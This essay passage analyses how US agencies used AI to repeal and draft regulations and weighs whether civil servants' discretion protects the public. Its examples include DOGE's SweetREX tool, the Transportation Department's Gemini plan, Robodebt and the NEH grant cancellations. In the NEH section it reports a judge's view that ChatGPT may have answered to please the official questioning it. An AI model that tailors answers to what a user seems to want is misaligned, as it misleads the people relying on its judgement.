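Better tools don't remove the objections that members of Congress want different things, that Congress has fewer programmes to automate than the president, and that many members don't want to check him. Members of the president's party depend on his popularity for re-election, and a majority that likes his policies may be glad to see him carry them out faster. Even if an AI system listed every unlawful act by the administration, the majority could ignore the list. Rozenshtein, who wants to give Congress more expertise, concedes that expertise doesn't guarantee political will.

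One reply is that such majorities are less common than the objection suggests. By Sanders and Schneier's count, government has been divided in 20 of the 28 Congresses since about 1970. An opposition majority in one house needs no one's signature to hold hearings, demand documents or refuse to pass a spending bill, and AI would help it do all three better. AI would help less with passing new laws, because overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House if every member votes, and a party with 230 seats would need 60 votes from the president's party.

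When an injured person brings a case, one judge can stop a programme, at least for a while, without a majority in Congress. This is a good reason to give the judiciary priority, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, and to help citizens bring cases. This check works much less well when a programme harms people who don't know about it.

Congress could also change what happens when it fails to agree. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. At present, the president can go ahead if Congress is too divided or reluctant to act, but under O'Keefe's rule that inaction would stop him. A loyal majority could still approve everything he asked for, but its members would have to vote for it in public. Congress would first have to pass the rule, probably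 over a veto or as part of a bill the president felt he had to sign.

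## What US federal agencies did with AI when cutting and writing rules

Federal agencies have gone further than Congress or the courts in using AI to change the law. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) promoted a tool that recommends which regulations to repeal, and by the end of that year the Department of Transportation was planning to have AI draft new ones. The officials behind both projects wanted AI to do in minutes what takes staff months, so their results are a fair test of whether AI removes bureaucratic friction.

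### How SweetREX works

SweetREX takes its name from Christopher Sweet, its main developer, who had until recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. He told officials from several agencies that it ran mostly on Gemini, Google's language model, according to beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, which excerpts a report in Wired. Earlier press reports had described a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool", which seems to be the same project. In the training material that makes up HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), released by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), one slide gives "DOGE" five steps to carry out and another gives the same five to "SweetREX AI":

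1. The software compares each section of a department's regulations with the statutes behind it, then recommends keeping the section, deleting it or deleting part of it. The staff who run the relevant programme review the recommendations in a spreadsheet.
2. It marks the cuts in a copy of the regulation. The staff settle the final list and suggest a legal procedure for each repeal.
3. It drafts the notices that the department has to publish. Lawyers rewrite them and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews agencies' rules for the White House.
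4. It groups similar public comments and writes responses. The staff review these and draft the final rule, and lawyers finish it.
5. It updates the department's earlier notifications, which staff and lawyers then check.

DOGE gave the model nine criteria for choosing what to cut. It derived them from *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies, and from one of President Trump's executive orders. Some criteria are legal, such as whether a rule has a clear basis in its statute. Others are political judgements, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, or whether it impedes innovation. DOGE lists only statutes and related documents on legal authority as source material for the model. Statutes seldom contain the figures needed to compare a mortgage rule's costs to lenders with its savings for borrowers.

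Schneier and Sanders predicted that leaders would steer an automated bureaucracy by changing a model's instructions, and DOGE tried this. It gave a model more than 8,000 words of instructions, which it described as a way of "enforcing" Trump's order, and advertised that users could easily modify the analysis. A later president who cared more about tenants could rewrite the criteria and run the same software on every housing regulation again.

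For each section, the reviewer starts with the tool's answer to whether a statute requires it. Congress leaves many rules to an agency's discretion, so a section can be legal even if the answer is "no". FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* points out that HUD's regulations cover matters such as sex discrimination in mortgage assistance and legal aid for people facing foreclosure. A clause that no statute requires could still matter a great deal to someone about to lose a house.

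### Who had to give reasons

DOGE required HUD staff to justify in writing their disagreements with the tool, and asked for more justification for keeping a section than for deleting one. Its instructions called deletion "the default case".

| What the tool found | What the reviewer wanted | Reasons the reviewer had to write |
|---|---|---|
| No statute requires the section | Delete it | None |
| No statute requires the section | Keep it | Three or four sentences |
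| A statute requires the section | Keep it | None |
| A statute requires the section | Delete it | About one sentence |

The same difference applied to individual clauses. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* claims that staff had to justify any disagreement in writing, and the released records largely support this. But the records mention no penalty for a reviewer who left the justification box empty.

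HUD received these instructions early. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes an email thread from late May and early June 2025, called "HUD Dereg Spreadsheets", with the instructions attached. Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the administration's use of AI, could only infer from the thread that AI had produced the spreadsheets. That inference is fairly safe, because the text of the instructions also appears in the SweetREX training material.

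Normally, officials who want to repeal a regulation have to justify the repeal. A colleague who objects can ask for more evidence or delay the draft, and the regulation stays in force in the meantime. At HUD, the software had already written a justification for each deletion it proposed. Reviewers could agree with one click, and not responding presumably made deletion more likely too, since deletion was the default.

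Suppose a reviewer receives 100 sections that the tool has marked for deletion and thinks 30 of them should stay. She has to write between 90 and 120 sentences and then go through her changes with DOGE, while a colleague who accepts all 100 deletions writes nothing. Reviewers can flag sections they think need rewriting for a separate process, but DOGE described this as "a last resort".

It is reasonable to ask staff for three or four sentences on why a regulation is worth keeping, and without a default they could defeat the president's order by never replying. But the reviewer has to know why the regulation exists, and a useful section could disappear because the person who could have defended it had left. About 2,300 HUD employees accepted an offer to resign in April 2025, according to Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026), and by June the general counsel's office had reportedly lost 39%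 of its staff, including many managing attorneys. DOGE told reviewers that lawyers would join the discussions of their changes "at times", when available.

AI reduced the work needed to impose this default on a whole department. A manager could set the same default with a spreadsheet, but someone would first have to write a reason for deleting each section, which could take a team of lawyers months.

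HUD still has to justify each repeal to the public and, if necessary, to a judge. DOGE planned to use the reviewers' explanations in drafting the published notices, so a one-sentence reason for a deletion could become part of the official justification. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

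### What happened at HUD and the consumer finance bureau

DOGE also planned to cut regulations well beyond housing. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* summarises slides that the Washington Post obtained in July 2025, in which DOGE claimed that 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations "can be deleted". Agencies were to finish their own lists of regulations to delete by September 1, which DOGE expected to take each agency less than four weeks. DOGE would then combine these into a single list covering half of all federal regulations. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* adds that DOGE aimed to eliminate them by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, in January 2026.

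The slides also claimed that the tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections at HUD in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day. That would be very fast for people reading both the regulation and the statute. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that the department had recently used the tool on hundreds of lines of regulation, perhaps more than 1,000. One said it had made several errors, which TechSpot describes as misreading the law.

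Nobody has published an error rate for the tool. If it were wrong about 5% of the time, it would have made about 54 mistakes at HUD and 10,000 across the government. Not all of them would be deletions, but under DOGE's default, staff would have to notice and argue against each one that was. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that a language model couldn't make reasoned judgements about *Loper Bright* because the decision only vaguely describes how Congress might delegate authority to an agency. This may be too pessimistic about newer models, but lawyers also disagree about how to apply the decision, so a yes or no in a spreadsheet would hide a lot of doubt.

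At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates banks and other lenders, DOGE reportedly used SweetREX to write "100% of deregulations". The Center for Progressive Reform repeats this figure but doesn't say how many rules were involved, and 200 repeals would be much more impressive than two. Even if SweetREX wrote every repeal, a political appointee could have already chosen which rules to repeal.

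It is unclear whether the work at HUD led to any repeals. A person familiar with the released records told FedScoop that neither the records nor the *Federal Register*, where agencies publish their rules, would show whether it did. HUD's inventory of its AI uses does not include SweetREX. *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, by Skerry, notes that the department has not commented on whether it deployed the tool. HUD employees evidently reviewed the tool's recommendations in 2025, but what the department did with their answers is unknown.

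### Checking policies against the president's priorities

Others in the administration also promoted this kind of review. A White House spokesperson said the administration was exploring "all options" for speeding up deregulation, according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*. In a playbook, the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which handles federal buildings and purchasing, told every agency to review all its internal and external policies and revise them to reflect "the administration's vision". FedScoop reports that officials sent the playbook to other agencies along with a template spreadsheet.

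Democracy Forward found that the playbook also recommended using AI to sort new documents from the administration by the administration's priorities and to help analyse the effects of policies. This looks like an early version of Rozenshtein's presidential preference model. It is much cruder because the agencies had a written list of priorities to check against, so the software didn't have to guess what Trump would think about something he had never mentioned.

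Democracy Forward also obtained records in which the Department of Veterans Affairs confirmed using AI to repeal guidance documents that did not fit the administration's agenda. Guidance explains how an agency interprets or plans to apply the law. It is easier to change than a regulation because agencies can usually withdraw it without public notice and comment. A president who wanted quick results from AI should probably start with guidance, even though it has less legal force.

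Some Republicans in Congress want to make AI reviews of regulations permanent. A bill that Representative Blake Moore introduced in January 2026 would have the White House budget office run one every year, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review*. Agencies would decide what to do about each rule the software identified, and the bill's backers say they don't want "automatic cuts". The bill's effect would depend largely on whether the budget office, like DOGE, treated deletion as the default.

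### The Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini

In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees attended a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini. The presenter took a topic from the audience, typed in some keywords and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee told ProPublica that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, where the government's binding rules appear. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations.

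That might be true by word count. A published rule usually begins with a long preamble that explains the agency's reasons, and the presenter reportedly called most of this "word salad". In the air pollution rule that Caputo describes, officials wrote 200 pages of introduction to change one number. A model could have written almost all of that document without helping anyone choose the number. But the preamble matters, because a judge who reviews the rule will look there for the agency's reasoning.

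The following month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said he wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a first version. According to meeting notes, he said the department didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone."

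"Good enough" is a sensible standard for a rule that corrects an outdated address, but it is much harder to defend for rules that keep gas pipelines from exploding. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. The economist Ben Zipperer, speaking about government in general at a panel discussion that Government Executive covered, said that a company will lose sales if its products get worse, but a public agency faces no such check.

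Even if the department met the 30-day target, most of the process would stay the same. Suppose a rule takes 24 months, and staff spend the first eight on research and drafting. If AI cuts those eight months to one, the rule takes 17 months, or 29% less time. The White House still has to review the draft, the public has to comment on it and the department has to reply. To save more time, the department would have to speed up these later stages or skip them.

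Checking could also become a bottleneck. Gemini could produce ten drafts in under four hours at 20 minutes each, but if a lawyer needs a week to check each one properly, checking them all will take her ten weeks. One employee who watched the demonstration thought the presenter imagined staff mainly proofreading Gemini's work. But a proofreader who doesn't know the subject could easily miss an omission, such as a missing exception for older aircraft.

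The department now has fewer people to do this checking. Its workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by almost 4,000 in Trump's second term, ProPublica reports, and it has lost over 100 attorneys. Justin Ubert, who works on cybersecurity at the department's transit agency, said at an AI conference that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down. He predicted that humans would eventually just monitor AI systems' interactions with one another. If the department removed people from the process before it could rely on the drafts, it would reduce delays but also lose those people's expertise.

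"Flooding the zone" suggests another way AI could reduce friction. If the department published 50 proposals in a month, the few safety groups and lawyers who usually respond to its rules wouldn't have time to read them all, and the department wouldn't have to overcome their objections to the ones they ignored.

There is little sign that this has happened. By January 2026 the department had used AI to draft one unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule, according to a staff member briefed on it. ProPublica did not name the rule, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has been published since. There appears to be no public record of Gemini drafting any published rule. Zerzan called his department the "point of the spear" for a wider federal effort, but two of the administration's senior technology officials doubted this, and one thought it was "very much a marketing thing".

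### Sorting public comments

Agencies had used AI to sort public comments for years before either of these projects, and most of that work is uncontroversial. DOGE planned to go further by having SweetREX summarise the arguments, draft the replies and then write the final rule. DOGE said the software could analyse hundreds of thousands of comments in a few minutes.

DOGE's estimates of the time AI would save are hard to take seriously. It assumed that lawyers would need ten hours without AI to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments, or nearly three comments a second, and 12 minutes with it. (FedScoop gives 36 hours and 2.4 hours for the comments, but those figures match the 93% saving that DOGE claimed for the whole process, from research to final rule.) The former Labor Department employee said that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to finish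 quickly. AI might therefore save more time than DOGE claimed, but DOGE probably didn't know what a proper review involves, since it thought lawyers could read that fast.

Grouping comments by argument can also hide an important comment. Suppose HUD proposes to delete a section on foreclosure and receives 60,000 comments. The software sorts them into 30 large groups, most of them for or against the plan in general terms. One legal aid lawyer points out that another regulation relies on a definition in the deleted section. Her comment belongs in a group of its own, and a reviewer who looks only at the biggest groups won't see it.

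The reviewer's choices matter even if the sorting is perfect. In training material that HUD released, DOGE told users to select the arguments "you believe should be in the Final Rule", but the law requires an agency to answer significant comments whether or not its officials like them. Elsewhere in it, DOGE referred to selecting "substantive" arguments, which is closer to the legal standard. A careful lawyer could therefore use the tool properly, but a careless or hostile one could leave out an inconvenient argument without deleting any comments.

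Different models might also summarise the same comments differently. On the same panel as Zipperer, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen worried about officials using Grok, an AI model from a company Elon Musk runs. Government Executive notes that critics have accused Grok of giving answers that match Musk's opinions. A slanted model could skew the summaries at every agency that used it.

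Sorting public comments better does not make officials more likely to change their minds. When the Office of Personnel Management proposed the job category that makes some career staff easier to fire, it received over 40,000 comments in 45 days. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reports that, by the agency's own count, about 94% opposed the plan. The agency finalised the rule anyway, as it was entitled to do.

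Public comments slow rulemaking mainly because an agency has to answer the significant ones. If a rule draws 300 distinct objections and a lawyer spends three hours on each, the replies take 900 hours, or more than 22 weeks of full-time work. A model could draft all 300 in an afternoon. Objectors could still sue if the answers were bad, but raising the objections would no longer delay the rule by five months. This could be one of AI's larger effects on rulemaking, and it would help any president add or remove regulation.

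### How many rules the administration has repealed

DOGE wanted to eliminate 100,000 regulations by January 2026. The administration's latest count, from July 2026, is that agencies had finalised or completed 752 deregulatory actions since October 1, 2025, and planned to eliminate another 702 rules, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. At face value, the 752 actions are less than 1% of DOGE's target, nearly six months after the deadline.

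However, the two figures measure slightly different things. DOGE counted sections when it described its work at HUD, and probably did the same for the whole government. One deregulatory action can remove a single sentence or dozens of sections. To reach 100,000 sections, the 752 actions would have had to remove an average of 133 each, about an eighth as many as the tool reviewed at HUD. The count of 752 also leaves out any repeals before October 2025. Even so, the administration very likely fell far short of its target.

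*Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration claims its plan will save $1.5 trillion, compared with a record $211.8 billion in the previous year's plan. Most of this comes from repealing the government's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger human health and welfare. Trump has claimed that the emissions policies based on that finding would cost $1.3 trillion. If that is the repeal's share, the rest of the plan saves about $200 billion, much the same as the year before. Liberal groups object that the administration's figures don't fully count the benefits of the rules it is removing. Repealing the 2009 finding was such a high priority that the administration would have found the staff to do it even without AI.

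### What else could explain the repeals

The July plan contained about twice as many deregulatory actions as were under way at any one time in Trump's first term. Agencies had no generative AI then, but several other things have also changed, so the increase does not by itself show that AI contributed.

In his second term, Trump ordered agencies to repeal ten regulations for each new one, up from two in his first term. A White House official said they expected to meet that ratio this year. Agency heads under that pressure will look for more rules to cut, regardless of what software their staff have. Trump's 2025 tax and spending law also prompted many of the new actions.

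Part of the increase may come from how the administration compiled the plan. It skipped the edition due in autumn 2025, so the July plan may include some actions that would have appeared then. The plan also covers dozens of agencies that used to make rules independently of the White House. Since *Slaughter*, which let the president fire their leaders at will, these agencies have had to coordinate their rules with the White House budget office. Including them could raise the total even if no agency was cutting any faster.

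Agencies can also save time by skipping the initial round of public comments. DOGE told HUD's reviewers to suggest a "direct final rule", which an agency publishes without proposing it first, for routine changes that were unlikely to attract serious objections. For urgent changes, reviewers could suggest an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. If an agency would otherwise spend two months collecting comments and six months answering them, it can save eight months this way without using AI.

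SweetREX could make this shortcut more tempting, though. It drafts a proposed rule and a direct final rule at the same time, because DOGE considered the extra effort "minimal". An official who is behind on the ten-for-one target then has both versions ready, and the direct final rule could be finished months earlier. Whether the official may lawfully choose it depends on the rule.

The effect of AI is hardest to separate from the effect of the staff cuts, which can hinder repeals as well as help them. The two changes may have encouraged each other, since a manager who expects software to write the rules will worry less about losing the people who wrote them. If HUD did use SweetREX to draft repeals, its depleted legal office may have received more drafts than it could safely check.

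## Whether human discretion protects the public or obstructs elected governments

Staff cuts and AI both leave fewer people who can object to a policy before it takes effect. How much the public loses depends on how those people used the chance to object. Some people think officials who delay or refuse an order protect the public from illegal or badly planned government. O'Keefe and colleagues hold a version of this view. Citing the sociologist Max Weber, they argue that a bureaucracy's partial independence from political leaders is part of how modern government works. Others object that these officials are effectively vetoing policy without having been elected to do so.

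The two sides agree about the easy cases. Hardly anyone thinks an inspector should obey an order to plant illegal rockets in an importer's container, or ignore the president's looser fireworks limits because she voted for his opponent. The hard cases are lawful orders that officials think are wrong. A 2026 essay from the Civitas Institute recounts a Senate hearing in which a witness named Bier stood by a social media post that Senator John Kennedy had read out. Bier had written that members of the armed forces should refuse unethical orders as well as illegal ones.

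If everyone in government refused to carry out policies they thought unethical, a president's programme would depend on the consciences of about two million people, and they wouldn't all object to the same presidents. An immigration agent who thinks it unethical to let anyone stay in the country illegally could refuse to carry out a Democratic president's amnesty.

### Open refusal and quiet delay

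Immigration agents have tried something similar in court. In *Crane*, several of them sued over the Obama administration's policy of not deporting many people who had come to the country as children, saying the policy required them to break the law. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2015 because the agents could not show that the policy had injured them. *Civil Servant Suits*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that federal employees do have a legal right to resist unlawful orders, though they rarely use it and few people understand it. The article concedes that allowing cases like *Crane* could let judges review every executive order that civil servants have to carry out, but it argues that the dangers are overstated. If AI carried out an order, there would be no civil servant to bring such a case.

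*Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019), by the legal scholar Jennifer Nou, describes resistance by officials as a normal part of American government. Nou was struck by how public it had become in Trump's first term, with civil servants openly defying directives in their official capacity. In an earlier post, summarised in Legal History Blog's *A History of Bureaucratic Resistance* (2016), she catalogued the tactics that officials have historically used against their superiors, in good faith and bad.

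Nou considers an ideal she calls a "reciprocal hierarchy", in which political appointees consult civil servants. Civil servants presumably owe something in return. If an appointee listened to the commission's economist explain the injury figures, he could expect her to help write the fireworks rule even if he overruled her. He would have a weaker claim on her help if he had refused to meet her.

A refusal is easier to defend when it is made openly. If the economist says publicly that she won't sign the injury estimate, the president can answer her, reassign her or change the estimate, and voters can judge who was right. None of this can happen if she says nothing and leaves the draft in a drawer for six months.

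Quiet delay is also hard to study, because an official who is stalling will usually blame the workload. The political scientist Rachel Potter looked for it in the timing of regulations. In *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), she argues that agencies get around oversight by Congress, the president and the courts by "slow-rolling" a rule when the political climate is against it and "fast-tracking" it when the climate is favourable. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, she contrasts this with the usual explanations for slow rulemaking, procedural hurdles and incompetence.

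Her book *Bending the Rules* extends the argument to other choices about procedure. Bernard Bell's review of it notes that agencies vary widely in how they involve the public and how long they accept comments. They make these choices partly to reduce the risk that someone will block the rule. Bell asks whether this amounts to "bureaucratic perfidy". It would be perfidious for the commission to publish a controversial fireworks rule the week before Christmas so that surgeons would miss it, but less so to wait for a new injury study that it expected to help its case.

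But an agency's career staff may not be the ones who set its strategy. The president's appointees run most agencies, and they may be stalling Congress or a court on his behalf. Potter's work is therefore good evidence that some delay is deliberate, but weaker evidence that career staff are using it against the president.

AI could make delay harder to justify and fast-tracking easier. If software could produce a draft in 20 minutes, an official would need a better reason for taking eight months. An outgoing administration could write dozens of rules in its last weeks, and the next president would have to spend time repealing them.

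### What political disagreement costs in federal contracts

The best measurement of how officials work under a president they oppose comes from federal procurement officers. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched the personnel records of almost two million federal employees with voter registration data for 1997 to 2019. Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. Among career civil servants, the proportion of Democrats hardly changed, and the president's party had almost no effect on their pay or on transfers out of Washington. Every president therefore works with many officials from the other party.

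To find out whether this matters, Spenkuch and colleagues looked at more than 15,000 procurement officers, who choose contractors and then monitor their work. They measured how far each contract went over budget:

Cost overrun = (actual cost − initial cost) ÷ initial cost

The study compared each officer's work in years when her party held the White House with her work in years when it didn't. Comparing Democratic officers with Republican ones could mislead, because they may work in different agencies and buy different things. The study also allowed for anything that affected all contracts in a given month.

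Across nearly 1.1 million contracts, overruns averaged 18.6% of the initial cost. They were about 1.1 percentage points lower, or roughly $1,100 on a $100,000 contract, when the officer and the president belonged to the same party. Nearly all of the effect came from contracts worth at least $25,000, where it was about 1.8 points. An officer's effort probably makes more difference on these contracts. The result was similar around the transitions from Bush to Obama and from Obama to Trump.

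This looks more like low morale than sabotage. Officers did not get noticeably more or harder work when the other party was in power. Federal employees in a large survey reported working harder and identifying more with their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House.

The effect is real but small, and an agency could easily lose more than 1% of a contract's value by handing the contract to software that misreads invoices. The effect may also be a poor guide to policy disputes, because an officer who hires a firm to repair a roof has no policy to resist. A lawyer who thinks looser fireworks limits will injure children does have a reason to stall. The personnel data also omit the names of law enforcement officers and staff in sensitive departments such as Defense, so they can't show how, for example, immigration agents behave under a president they dislike.

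Spenkuch and colleagues conclude that protecting civil servants from politics has a drawback, although most people regard it as a mark of good government. They did not try to measure the benefits. For example, a procurement officer who is hard to fire may be better able to refuse a request to give a contract to the president's donor.

### Robodebt

The benefit of human checks is easier to see in a programme that removed them. Australia pays unemployment benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office, however, had employers' figures for a whole year or for the length of a job. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records to find people it had paid too much. If someone did not supply other evidence, it spread the tax office's figure evenly, often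 across all 26 fortnights of the year, and recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the average every time:

Alleged debt = benefit paid − benefit due on average income, added up over every fortnight on benefits

Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above $100. (The real rates were more complicated.) A kitchen hand earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. Then the restaurant closes, and she claims $500 for each of the remaining 13 fortnights.

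| | What happened while she was on benefits | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. But people on unemployment benefits are unusually likely to have irregular incomes, so the department was using the method on a group it suited poorly.

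Officials had used averages before, but they had also checked many cases by hand and could ask an employer for payslips. They investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. After automating the process, the department expected to handle about 783,000 in 2016–17. Recipients now had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If the kitchen hand had lost hers, or the letter went to an old address, the department used the average.

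In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

None of this required modern AI. The department's software divided one number by another and applied a rule, which a clerk could have done with a calculator. It was not trained on data, and it could not read a letter from the kitchen hand explaining that the restaurant had closed. A modern language model could read the letter, but it would still produce a false debt if it were instructed to use the average anyway.

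Officials had known about the problem from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that the law did not allow the government to calculate debts this way. The proposal went to the cabinet without that warning. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services about the false debts she was seeing. That March a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question into open court, but Human Services did not appeal and kept sending the letters. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft.

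The government conceded in November 2019, when Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court. It stopped relying on averages alone that month and began repaying people in 2020. It also agreed to a A$112 million settlement on top of the refunds. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

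Supporters of human discretion can point to Australia's Robodebt scheme, where hundreds of thousands of false debts followed once the department stopped checking cases individually. But the scheme also shows that human officials won't necessarily resist an illegal programme. Officials designed it and ran it for years after their own lawyers had objected. Most of the people who saw the problem lacked the power to stop it, and several who could have stopped it went along with it.

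The check that would have helped the kitchen hand was also an ordinary one. Under the old system, someone had to ring the restaurant, which did not require an official to risk her career by refusing an order.

### The humanities grants

Court records describe in unusual detail a US case in which officials used a chatbot. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) gives grants to scholars, archives and museums. By law, its chairperson decides on grants after advice from experts and a council. In spring 2025, two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh, set out to cancel grants awarded under President Biden. NEH staff had first rated the grants "high", "medium" or "low" by how much they promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

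According to the ruling of Judge McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), Fox then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of more than 1,100 grants, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and add a brief explanation. The words "at all" set a very low bar, and ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced cities' building codes and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old medical books with paper flaps, on the grounds that the plan promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

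McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by asking the question neutrally and comparing the answers.

Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He saw that some of the explanations made no sense, and on April 1 he emailed Fox that grants with no DEI component should continue, but acknowledged that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. They wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the endowment. On April 3 Fox reported that letters for 1,208 of the 1,220 grants to organisations had gone out that night.

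ChatGPT probably had less influence over which grants were cancelled than the publicity suggested. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40 of those awarded under Biden, so roughly 97% were going to be cancelled whatever the chatbot answered. ChatGPT mainly supplied a written reason for each cancellation. As with the deletions DOGE proposed at the housing department, a person would otherwise have had to do this work, writing more than a thousand reasons by hand, and might have noticed that the flap books had nothing to do with DEI.

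Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act fast "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations." Fox told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh admitted under oath that the White House had applied none and that the claim was a tactic to save time. Even someone who thinks civil servants should obey the president without delay has reason to object, because two junior appointees were invoking the president's authority to overrule the official whom Congress had put in charge.

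The courts acted more slowly than DOGE but eventually reversed the cancellations. In July 2025 McMahon temporarily suspended them and stopped the government from spending the money elsewhere. On May 7, 2026 she ruled that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants and that choosing them for their connection to DEI violated the First Amendment. More than $100 million was at stake, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). A scholar who had planned to spend 2025 on research still lost much of that year.

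The government suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. Judge McMahon did not accept this. If she had, any official could have avoided the First Amendment by asking a chatbot an unconstitutional question.

The software also made the case easier to prove. At first the government gave the court only 27 documents, which did not explain how anyone had chosen the grants. After McMahon ruled that this wasn't the whole record, the plaintiffs could rely on spreadsheets with a column headed "DEI Rationale". An official who rejects a grant because she dislikes the subject can keep her reason to herself. The software left hundreds of written reasons for a judge to read, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI will make abuses harder to expose. Such records help only if officials keep them and a court can force their release.

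### Foreign students' visas

AI's role in the visa cases is less clear. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke", in which AI would help officials review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas and other groups that the US government classes as terrorist. A model can easily find posts about Gaza, but judging whether a post that condemns Israel's bombing also supports Hamas is much harder, and careful human readers would often disagree.

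Two academic associations sued over the wider policy of arresting and deporting foreign students and scholars for pro-Palestinian views, and the case went to trial in Boston that July. Witnesses described the officials' role much more clearly than that of any AI system. Peter Hatch of the Department of Homeland Security said analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hatred of Israel or Jews. The analysts sent reports on a small fraction of these people to the State Department, where officials decided whether to revoke their visas. Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the policy violated the First Amendment.

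Human officials read the files in at least some cases, and the government still broke the law. Their judgement offered little protection because the policy itself was at fault and the analysts had been told what to look for.

Another operation that spring looked more like Robodebt. Immigration and Customs Enforcement checked the names of about 1.3 million foreign students against a federal crime database and got about 6,400 matches. Officials then terminated thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their permission to study, sometimes because of a traffic offence or a dismissed charge. Matching names doesn't require AI. Homeland Security officials told Judge Ana Reyes that 10 to 20 employees had done the work. Even if 15 people had spent three weeks on nothing else, each would have had to review about 28 matches a day.

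Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, judges around the country ordered the government to restore individual records, and by the end of April it had said it would restore them all. The courts acted far faster here than in Australia. The students found out at once, often from their universities, and many could find a lawyer. A person on benefits who gets a letter about a $5,850 debt may assume the government is right.

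### When officials use discretion badly

Human discretion can also harm the public. In the American South before 1965, county registrars decided whether people had passed a literacy test to vote. They could ask a white applicant to read a simple sentence and a Black applicant to explain an obscure clause of the state constitution. Congress protected Black voters by taking that discretion away. A uniform rule was better than the registrars' judgement, and software that applied the rule would have been better too.

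Discretion can also produce uneven results without anyone planning it. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how often US immigration judges granted asylum. One Miami judge granted it in 5% of Colombian cases and another in 88%. Differences between the cases probably don't explain the whole gap. An applicant assigned to the first judge would have good reason to prefer a more consistent system, but one assigned to the second might not.

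An administration can use this unevenness among judges to justify central control, then set a standard that refuses nearly everyone. Consistency is an improvement only if the standard is fair or people can challenge it. A single unfair standard is at least easier to challenge than the separate habits of 200 judges, because one court case can change it for everyone.

### Which kinds of friction are worth keeping

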